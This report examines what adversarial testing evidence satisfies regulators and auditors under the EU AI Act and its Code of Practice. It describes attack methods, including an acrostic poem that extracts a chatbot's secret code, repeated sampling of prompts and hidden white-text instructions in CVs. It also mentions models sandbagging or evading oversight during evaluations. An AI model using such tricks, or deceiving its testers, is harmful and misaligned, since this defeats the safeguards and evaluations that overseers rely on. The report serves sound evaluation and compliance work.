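# What counts as adequate adversarial testing evidence for regulators and auditors

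## What adversarial testing evidence is and who asks for it

Adversarial testing of an AI model means deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, in order to find and fix weaknesses. It is called red teaming when people or programs play the attacker, usually with freedom to choose their own methods. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and traces the idea's use in computing to the US National Security Agency in the 1980s. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held until then.

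Governments have since written the practice into law and guidance. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing (the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces the wording). The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives these providers one way to show that they comply. The European Commission says they are few in number. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 to help organisations manage and mitigate AI risks, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

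Somebody then has to read what the testers produce and decide what it proves. This is hard partly because the term "red-teaming" covers so many different activities. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly reported exercises, surveyed about a hundred research papers, and found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, what its target should be, who should do it or what should follow from it. Without that agreement, a company that reports only that it "red-teamed" its model has told the reader very little.

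### An attempt, a response and a label

Suppose an online bakery gives its chatbot a discount code, CRUMPET, and instructs it never to disclose the code. A tester asks for the code outright, and the chatbot declines. The tester then asks for a seven-line poem about breakfast in which the first letters of the lines spell the code, and the chatbot writes it. The tester counts any response that reveals the code in any form as a success, so they log the first attempt as a "failure" and the second as a "success". A more serious test might check whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, but each record would still contain an input, an output and a verdict. An attack corpus is a stored collection of such inputs, often with their outputs and verdicts.

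The verdict is the least reliable of the three. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls whatever issues the verdict the "judge", which may be a person, a simple text search or another language model. The paper distinguishes the judge from the success criterion it approximates. In the bakery example, a text search for the word CRUMPET would miss the poem and record the attack as a failure, even though the chatbot had leaked the code.

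Test results also depend on the model's settings. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an adversarial prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try, and changing the model's instructions can alter the result altogether. If a log omits the model version and configuration, its results are hard to interpret and even harder to reproduce.

### What exactly was under attack

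The bakery's chatbot is a product built on a language model, probably from another company. It also includes the bakery's instructions, perhaps a filter on outgoing messages, and the ordinary software of a web shop. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that most AI systems are built this way and that attackers target the weakest part. Components that are each safe can combine into an unsafe system, though good controls can also secure a system made of insecure parts.

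A result for the model therefore does not carry over to the product. A filter may stop the acrostic even if the bare model writes it, and a badly built connection to the shop's database may leak the code even if the model refuses. European law defines the two separately. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model is something that companies can build into many downstream systems, and a general-purpose AI system is something built on such a model. Majumdar and colleagues complain that current practice concentrates on models and neglects the systems around them. Anyone reading a test report needs to know which version was tested and which safeguards were switched on.

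An intruder could get the discount code without using the chatbot, by tricking a bakery employee out of a password and finding it in the company's files. Security firms also use "red teaming" for rehearsals of this kind of break-in. The Code, whose English text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, uses the term in both senses, once for a method of evaluating a model's behaviour and once for a check on network and physical access. So a sentence such as "the red team found no critical issues" may describe people who spent two weeks trying to get into a data centre. That would be evidence about whether the model could be stolen, but not about what it would help a stranger do.

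### Who needs the evidence, and for what

The provider develops the model or system and places it on the market under its own name. It first uses attack results to fix weaknesses. Later, it uses the same results as evidence for outsiders when it has to justify a release or show that it has met a legal duty. These uses conflict because a long list of successful attacks is useful for repair but looks bad in a compliance file. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security field that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may learn less about possible vulnerabilities.

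Under the Act, a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work, as the bakery does. It wants to know whether the system will work reliably on its own premises and with its own customers, which the provider's file is seldom enough to establish. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) says that providers should supply evidence of capabilities and known limitations, and that deployers must justify that this evidence applies locally.

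External testers mostly supply evidence, but they also need it, because a provider can dismiss a weakness that nobody else can reproduce. The Act allows for such testers, as the European Commission's *Recital 114* page refers to "internal or independent external testing". The organizer of a public attack contest is an external tester in this broad sense, though not necessarily an independent one.

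Several bodies share enforcement of the AI Act, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles general-purpose models directly, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information, request access to a model for its own evaluations, require mitigation, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover and have a model withdrawn. It prefers to begin with technical talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The regulator therefore reads a file of attack results to decide whether to accept it, ask for more or evaluate the model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can evaluate a model directly, and appoint independent experts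 to do so, if the provider's information is insufficient.

Auditing can include testing, but the two are different. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technologies and claims that assures others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor may run attacks or spend the whole engagement checking how somebody else ran them. Investors, insurers and business customers rely on the auditor's conclusion because they cannot see the underlying material, much of which is confidential for good reason.

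### From the log to the decision

In a hypothetical case, a third party runs a contest that yields 20,000 attack prompts. A model provider replays each prompt once, an automatic grader flags 12 successes, people confirm all 12, and the provider files the result as its adversarial testing. The prompts are a crowdsourced attack corpus because many outside contributors wrote them. The provider's procedure is a static replay because the prompts don't change in response to the model's behavior.

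The argument here has four stages, and each needs its own support. The first is the log, with its 20,000 prompts, responses and labels. The second is the measured attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader and the reviewers judged successful, which is 12 in 20,000, or 0.06%. The third is a claim about risk, perhaps that people who set out to misuse the model will rarely succeed. The fourth is a decision, such as to release the model or, for a regulator, to ask no further questions.

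The first step is mostly bookkeeping, though not entirely. In the case as described, people checked the 12 responses that the grader flagged, but nobody read the other 19,988. If the grader misses acrostics, it will have missed any in those responses.

The main difficulty is getting from the rate to the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. These figures indisputably describe the trial's patients. Expecting the same in other patients is an inference that depends on how the trial's patients compare with them. Calling the treatment "superior" also requires an evaluation, because someone has to decide that three-year survival is the right measure and that side effects or cost do not outweigh it. The 0.06% likewise describes one set of prompts and one configuration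 of one model. Applying it to future attackers requires an argument that the contest's prompts resemble what those attackers will try, and calling the model safe requires a further argument about what counts as harm.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a success rate alone does not measure risk, because it leaves out severity. Twelve leaked discount codes and twelve usable sets of instructions for a nerve agent give the same 0.06% success rate. A signatory of the Code has to estimate both probability and severity, and compare the estimate with acceptance criteria that it has set out and justified, before deciding whether to go ahead.

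All six adversarial testing exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined revealed problematic behaviour, but none ended in a decision to withhold the model. Developers proposed or made fixes, but often published so little about them that outsiders could hardly tell whether the fixes had solved the problems.

### Adequate for which claim?

Nobody can therefore grade a body of attack results as adequate in general, because the same results may amply support one claim and be worthless for another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes claims about AI systems one at a time and checks whether the test measures the property each claim names and covers the relevant aspects of that property. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* adds that no universal accuracy threshold will work. An assessor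 has to justify how much evidence is enough, given the claim, the severity of the possible errors and whether they can be undone. Where feasible, the assessor should set that standard before testing starts.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study which reported that attacks in the category of political activities, which OpenAI explicitly prohibited, succeeded more than 80% of the time against two OpenAI models. They reread the ten prompts behind that figure and judged that answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. The models may well have answered as the study reported, but that does not show that a safeguard failed.

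The most important distinction here is between claims that a weakness exists and claims that weaknesses are rare. A single confirmed success is enough to show that a weakness exists. The breakfast poem proves that the bakery's chatbot can leak its code, no matter who wrote the prompt or how many others failed. Much red teaming aims only to find such a success. Showing that weaknesses are rare takes different evidence, because a failed attack shows only that this attack failed on that occasion. Failed attacks support a wider claim only if they are a fair sample of what attackers would do and were tried a fair number of times.

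The number of attempts alone can change the measured success rate. In the same earlier study, 31% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts succeeded against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat model when each was sent once, without any disguise. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts to the same model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output highly random, and for 83% of the prompts at least one response counted as a success. They used a different judge, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they expected the judges to mostly agree. An attacker could repeat each prompt 50 times just as easily. Sampling can also be skewed, since Feffer and colleagues found that crowds working under time pressure drift towards the harms that are easiest to produce and may leave the difficult ones untested.

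In the hypothetical case, the 12 confirmed successes are good evidence of 12 ways to make that version of the model misbehave, and fixing them would be valuable. But the provider would like the AI Office to treat the 19,988 failures as reassurance, and those came from trying each prompt once, without adapting any of them to the model. The AI Act requires testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", meaning the large-scale harms peculiar to the most capable models. The question is whether replaying entries from someone else's contest can meet that duty and, if not, what the provider would have to add. If the testing falls short, the records are checkbox documentation, which proves that a required activity took place but adds no support to the safety claim.

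## Working out which duty in the EU AI Act applies

Whether 20,000 replayed prompts are enough depends first on what the EU AI Act requires of the company filing them. The Act has separate rules for models and systems, and it explicitly requires "adversarial testing" only from providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Other companies may still have to show that a product withstands attack, but under different articles, from a later date and usually to a different authority.

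### Which providers Article 55 covers

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk.

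Attack results will not help much with that argument, because the class depends on what a model can do, and a low attack success rate may only show that the model usually refuses to do it.

### The wording of Article 55(1)(a)

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The duty is a single clause, and *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article with its recitals, reproduces it in full.

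A protocol is a written procedure that sets out how a test will run before anyone runs it. The Act names no protocol and does not define "standardised". The word could mean that a recognised body has published the procedure, or merely that the provider follows the same procedure every time. Since the clause treats adversarial testing as part of model evaluation, the requirement most naturally covers adversarial testing too. A fixed procedure can conflict with red teaming, which is valuable largely because people try things that nobody planned. The two are compatible if the protocol fixes the testers' access, their time and the definition of success, but lets them choose the attacks. A static replay is far easier to standardise, because every model gets the same inputs and the same grader, but the attacker cannot respond to what the model does.

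The Act does not define "state of the art" either, but the phrase makes the duty stricter as the field improves. A procedure that was good enough in 2025 may fall short in 2027 without any change in the law. For the provider with the contest prompts, the size of the collection matters less than whether competent testers would still work this way. If specialists routinely revise an attack after each refusal, a single pass through a fixed list is hard to defend as state of the art.

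"Conducting" is the easiest part for this provider because it ran the prompts against its own model, which is conducting a test in the ordinary sense, whoever wrote the prompts. Its position would be weaker if it had filed the contest's results for another company's model or for an earlier version of its own. Under Recital 114, testers may be internal or external, and a model should be evaluated "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", so a provider that starts testing after release is late. Recitals help interpret the articles but do not create duties of their own.

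Section 2 of Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider has to describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe in detail the measures it put in place for internal or external adversarial testing, such as red teaming, and any adaptations of the model, such as fine-tuning. Article 53 requires the provider to keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. A success rate of 12 in 20,000 covers only the results. The provider would still have to explain how the automatic grader works, why each prompt ran only once and what such a test is likely to miss.

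The purpose clause is probably the hardest for a contest corpus to satisfy. Under the definition that the Future of Life Institute prints beside the article, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A prompt that gets a bakery's chatbot to reveal a discount code is unrelated to these risks. An assessor therefore needs to know how many of the 20,000 prompts relate to systemic risks, which the provider's success rate does not show.

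A provider can hardly claim to be looking for systemic risks with prompts that could not reveal any. This holds even though "with a view to" describes an aim and not an outcome, and even though the adversarial testing need not cover everything, since Article 55(1)(b) separately requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The adversarial testing clause also covers mitigation, so the 12 confirmed successes ought to lead to a fix and a new test. A filing that reports only the count does not show that the provider has met this part of the duty.

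### What a provider gains from a code or a standard

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Under Article 55(2), a provider that complies with one has a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator must initially presume that the provider meets the obligations the standard covers. Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a standard is available, but codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", according to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from July 2026. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

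The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, but Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code. The recital about relying on codes also cites Article 54(2), which deals with representatives of foreign providers, when the drafters presumably meant 55(2).

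According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and are implementing it. An auditor should treat a signature as a commitment to certain practices. The AI Office can still examine whether the provider tested its models as the Code requires. The Code's requirements for model evaluations are much more detailed than the Act's.

### What the Act requires of high-risk systems instead

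The Act treats an AI system as high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Systems can also be high-risk under Annex I, as regulated products or their safety components. The main provisions on testing high-risk systems (Articles 9, 15 and 43 and Annex IV) do not use the words "adversarial testing".

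Article 9 makes testing part of risk management. The provider tests the system to find the most suitable measures against its risks and to check that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. It must finish this testing before the system goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Article 55 does not require the provider to set thresholds in advance. If Article 9 applied to the contest replay, the provider could not calculate 0.06% and then decide that this was low enough.

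The risk assessment under Article 9 must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, gives the definition as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Some attacks clearly fit this definition because they are quite predictable, such as a job applicant trying to trick a hiring tool.

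Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is the provision closest to adversarial testing. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's safeguards must deal with corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't specify how the provider must prove resilience. In practice, a provider will struggle to do so without attacking its own system, but an auditor cannot fault the provider merely because it never ran an exercise called "red teaming".

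Under a new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions there counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. It must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements.

The high-risk rules have stricter documentation requirements than Annex XI. Annex IV requires the testing procedures, information about the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, the test logs, and all test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Under the amended Article 11, the documentation must demonstrate that the system complies and give authorities the information they need to assess it, in a clear form. Small and mid-sized companies may supply the same elements in a simplified form.

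Often, though, nobody outside the company reads this file before the product goes on sale. Article 43 lets providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, assess their own conformity. Within Annex III, independent assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, have a role only for biometric systems, as the European Union confirms in a recital to the Omnibus. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure of the relevant product law. If that law lets a manufacturer skip outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer can skip it only if it has also applied standards or common specifications (a substitute the Commission can issue) that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

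### The dates, and the standards that are late

| Rules | Apply from | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Usually the provider, then market authorities |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | The procedure in the relevant product law |
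| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | National authorities or the AI Office |

Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The original general date was 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the dates for high-risk systems. European Union lawmakers explained that standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and that many member states had not yet set up the authorities to apply the rules. They also instructed the Commission to ask the European standards organisations, "without undue delay", for further material to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product law.

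The delay matters for anyone judging evidence because Article 9 requires thresholds without setting any, and Article 15 requires resilience without specifying how much. Standards are supposed to turn these requirements into procedures that an engineer can follow and an auditor can check. Where no standard exists yet, the provider has to justify its own choices, and a reviewer has to decide whether the justification is adequate.

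The high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A hiring tool that launches in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. How long may depend on whether replacing its underlying language model with a newer one counts as a significant design change. The Omnibus does not specify this.

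### How the AI Office can check a provider's file

Under Article 91, the AI Office, acting for the Commission, can request the documentation that a provider has drawn up and any further information it needs to assess compliance. In the contest case, the office could ask for the 19,988 responses that no person has read.

Article 92 allows the Commission to conduct its own evaluations when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. A provider can therefore still face an evaluation even if it has submitted extensive documentation.

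The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for these evaluations. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The access that the Commission requests must suit the aims of the evaluation. It may include the model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behaviour), the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. The Commission can request as much access as the provider's own employees have. Providers must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, which presumably rules out a cap on requests that makes repeated attacks impractical.

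The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's work on the model. Otherwise the provider could read the Commission's attacks as they arrived and patch those particular weaknesses before the evaluation ended. The regulation sets independence criteria for any outside experts who carry out the evaluation.

The AI Office could use this to test the claim behind the 0.06%. Its evaluators could take prompts that failed in the replay, send each one many times, and rewrite them in response to the model's refusals.

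Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The first of these powers does not mention Article 55. Poor adversarial testing alone is therefore not a clear ground for a request under Article 93, unless an evaluation has raised a serious concern or the failure also shows in the Article 53 documentation.

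A fine does not require such a finding. Article 101 allows one when a provider intentionally or negligently infringes the Act's relevant provisions, refuses access for an evaluation, fails to carry out a measure under Article 93, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

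Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve only as evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so a provider could attach test records but could not overwhelm the reader with 20,000 transcripts. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, and can keep a model off the market based on an apparent infringement.

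The European Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct in question or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Each information request or other investigative step restarts the five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total. A provider that deletes its logs once a model has shipped may have to defend an old test without them.

### The first requests for information

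The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Mätzler describes the requests as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55.

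Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which includes an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reports that the Commission asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

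Virkkunen did not name the companies. Some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months, so not receiving a request does not show that the AI Office found a provider's testing satisfactory. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send another, and the company may be fined if it still does not answer.

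The Commission has not published the questions, the list of recipients or the replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether it asked for attack logs, success rates or grading rules, or whether it rejected anything it received. The question about external evaluators suggests that the Commission is interested in testing conditions, but there is still no public example of adversarial testing that the AI Office has accepted or rejected.

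### Three companies, three sets of duties

Suppose first that the provider with the contest prompts makes a frontier model, trained with well over 10^25 operations. Article 55 applies to the provider in full, and the AI Office supervises it. The provider can include the replay in its documentation as one test among others, with an explanation of what the test covered and how. If it told the AI Office that "extensive red teaming" had produced a 0.06% success rate, but left out that each prompt ran once and never changed, it would risk a fine for misleading information even if the model was safe.

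If another company builds a hiring tool on that model and sells it under its own name, that company is the provider of a high-risk system, unless the tool's function is limited enough to be exempt under Article 6(3). The exemption for a narrow procedural task might cover software that only converts CVs to a common format, but not software that ranks applicants. From 2 December 2027 the company must meet Articles 9 and 15, keep signed test reports and assess its own conformity.

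The frontier provider's evidence will be of limited use to the company. Tests with prompts about nerve agents reveal little about whether an applicant can manipulate the ranking by hiding the instruction "rank this candidate first" in white text on a white page. The company needs to test its tool with doctored CVs and decide beforehand how often such tricks may change a ranking. It may need help from the model's provider to do this. The amended Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the company needs for full compliance, and breaches are punishable by fines. If the model provider neglects its own duties under Articles 53 to 55, the company can already complain through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

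The hiring company would normally answer to a national authority. If the frontier provider had built and sold the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. National supervision started slowly. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of their contact points for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

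The bakery from the previous section runs a customer chatbot that is neither a frontier model nor a high-risk system, so the Act does not require anybody to test whether it leaks discount codes. Since 2 August 2026, the chatbot's provider has had to design it to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. The provider is the software vendor if the bakery bought a finished product, or the bakery if it had the chatbot developed and runs it under its own name.

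Another rule could apply even to a small provider if its chatbot generates images. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The safeguards must take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them. This rule also does not explicitly require adversarial testing, but a provider that has never tried to defeat its own filter will find it hard to show that the filter is adequate. A recital mentions red-teaming and clarifies that the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate testing where national law permits it.

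## Meeting the Code of Practice on model evaluations

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code has several pages on model evaluations, which Article 55 covers in a single clause. When the chapter came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test. Regulators and auditors will mostly judge attack results by this chapter, although no provider has to sign it.

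### What a signature is worth

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code in three rounds of consultation. According to the European Commission, it imposes no obligations beyond those already in the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states in its opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could in principle follow every measure and still infringe the Act. A signatory that skips part of the chapter has not automatically infringed the Act, but it can no longer rely on the Code for that part and presumably has to show compliance some other way.

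Signing still has advantages. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and the trade news site PYMNTS reports that commitments under the Code may count in a company's favour when the Commission sets a fine. For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

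The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A further company, xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list doesn't show how many of the 21 have a model that the chapter covers. Companies without one may sign the chapter voluntarily, in which case they specify which models they will apply it to. Meta refused to sign the Code, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

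The European Commission's *General FAQ* says non-signatories are expected to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. The Code is therefore a standard for comparison even for companies that reject it. Mätzler similarly concludes from the AI Office's first formal requests that it expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way.

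### Red teaming is one method among several

Measure 3.2 is the chapter's main provision on testing. It requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its tools and setup allow it to do) and its effects. The evaluations must cover the modalities relevant to the risk, such as text, images or audio. If an attacker could hide instructions in an image, text prompts alone don't test for that attack.

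In Measure 3.2, Samwald and colleagues list red teaming as an example of an evaluation method, alongside question sets, benchmarks, simulations, human uplift studies and "model organisms". Human uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait in order to study it. Because these methods are only examples, Measure 3.2 alone would allow a signatory to leave out red teaming, but Article 55 of the Act explicitly requires adversarial testing.

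Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing, which aims to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's capabilities and properties that nobody designed. Running a program that sends 20,000 stored prompts to a model counts as open-ended testing only if somebody reads the answers and follows up the strange ones. The contest that produced the prompts may have been open-ended, but the contestants were exploring the models that the organizer gave them, which may not include the one in the provider's filing.

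The measure also requires signatories to design their evaluations using information from outside the model, such as incident databases, research literature and expert interviews. A provider should therefore be able to explain why it chose its attacks for the risk it was testing. It will struggle to do so if it used the contest prompts because they were available.

### The three tests of rigour

Appendix 3.1 is only a few lines long and requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Samwald and colleagues define each of these in the glossary and give examples of how a provider might demonstrate it.

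| Requirement | Meaning | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as science allows in the test setting, without flaws of method | Large enough samples; statistical significance and power; disclosure of test settings; control of confounding variables; keeping test data out of training; repeated runs under varied conditions; close inspection of outputs; blinding of human labellers, or figures on how often they agree; techniques to measure or reduce the model's ability to evade oversight |
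| External validity | The result can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test | A record of the test environment, its differences from the real world and its diversity |
| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Peer review; reproduction by independent third parties; secure release of data, code and methods to the AI Office; use of public interfaces, technical standards and tools |

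If one of these techniques is missing, an auditor can ask what the provider did instead but cannot reject the evaluation for that reason alone, because the glossary allows the proof to vary with the risk and the method.

The contest replay does best on reproducibility. A second team using the same prompts, grader, model version and settings should get a number close to 12, though perhaps not exactly 12, because the model's output is partly random.

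It does worse on internal validity, despite the large sample. Each prompt ran once, under one set of conditions. The people who confirmed the 12 successes saw only responses that the grader had already flagged, so they knew what verdict to expect, a bias that blinding is meant to prevent. The provider may also have trained the model on the contest prompts, deliberately or by accident, in which case the model may refuse those prompts and little else. The glossary mentions respecting canary strings as one precaution. These are unique pieces of text that test authors put in their files so that developers can recognise the files and leave them out of training data.

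For external validity, the provider would have to document how the replay differs from real misuse. Documenting this should not be difficult, but it would weaken the filing, because the most obvious difference is that real attackers can try again.

### How researchers spell out rigour

Researchers were already discussing the three requirements before the Code adopted them. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed them for general-purpose models when, according to the paper, no standards existed to promote the quality of evaluations of these models. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) compiled practices that may promote the three requirements. It came out in May 2025, two months before the final Code, and its intended readers include providers of models with systemic risk and policymakers who have to assess the rigour of evaluations.

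RAND organises its suggestions by the four stages of an evaluation, which are design, implementation, execution and documentation. The suggestions draw on established practice in fields including machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics and biology. A reviewer can use the stages to work out where an evaluation went wrong. In the contest case, the provider should have defined success and decided on the number of attempts at the design stage, and checked the grader during implementation. By the documentation stage, the provider can disclose these omissions but cannot correct them.

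RAND's method-specific suggestions are for human uplift studies and benchmarks, so red teamers have only its cross-cutting suggestions, which may apply to many types of evaluation.

In July 2026, nine countries and the EU published more concrete advice through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which cites Appendix 3 of the Code, recommends running each test item several times and reporting the uncertainty. It notes that a model's outputs still vary at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Evaluators should keep full logs of both the model and the grader, and check an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The 12 flagged responses in the contest case are not a representative sample, because they leave out every response the grader did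 not flag.

The Network explicitly leaves red-team testing out of scope, even automated tests of whether a model refuses. A provider can borrow from the document but cannot present it as a standard for adversarial testing, and some of the advice transfers badly. For example, the Network tells evaluators to refine their prompts on separate items from those they report. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. This prevents evaluators from overestimating a general ability by fitting their prompts to particular questions. But an attacker who wants the answer to one dangerous question can tune the attack to that question for weeks, and needs to succeed only once. A red team that simulates this attacker has to tune its attack in the same way, and should report how much tuning it took.

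### Matching the people who would misuse the model

A model that refuses a request may still be capable of fulfilling it. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires elicitation, technical work to bring out the most a model can do. Signatories must minimise the risk of underestimating the model and the risk that it deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately performing badly in a test). Samwald and colleagues mention techniques including more computing time per answer, fine-tuning, better prompts, and better tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in several steps).

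The appendix requires signatories to match, at a minimum, the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario and the context in which signatories expect people to use the model.

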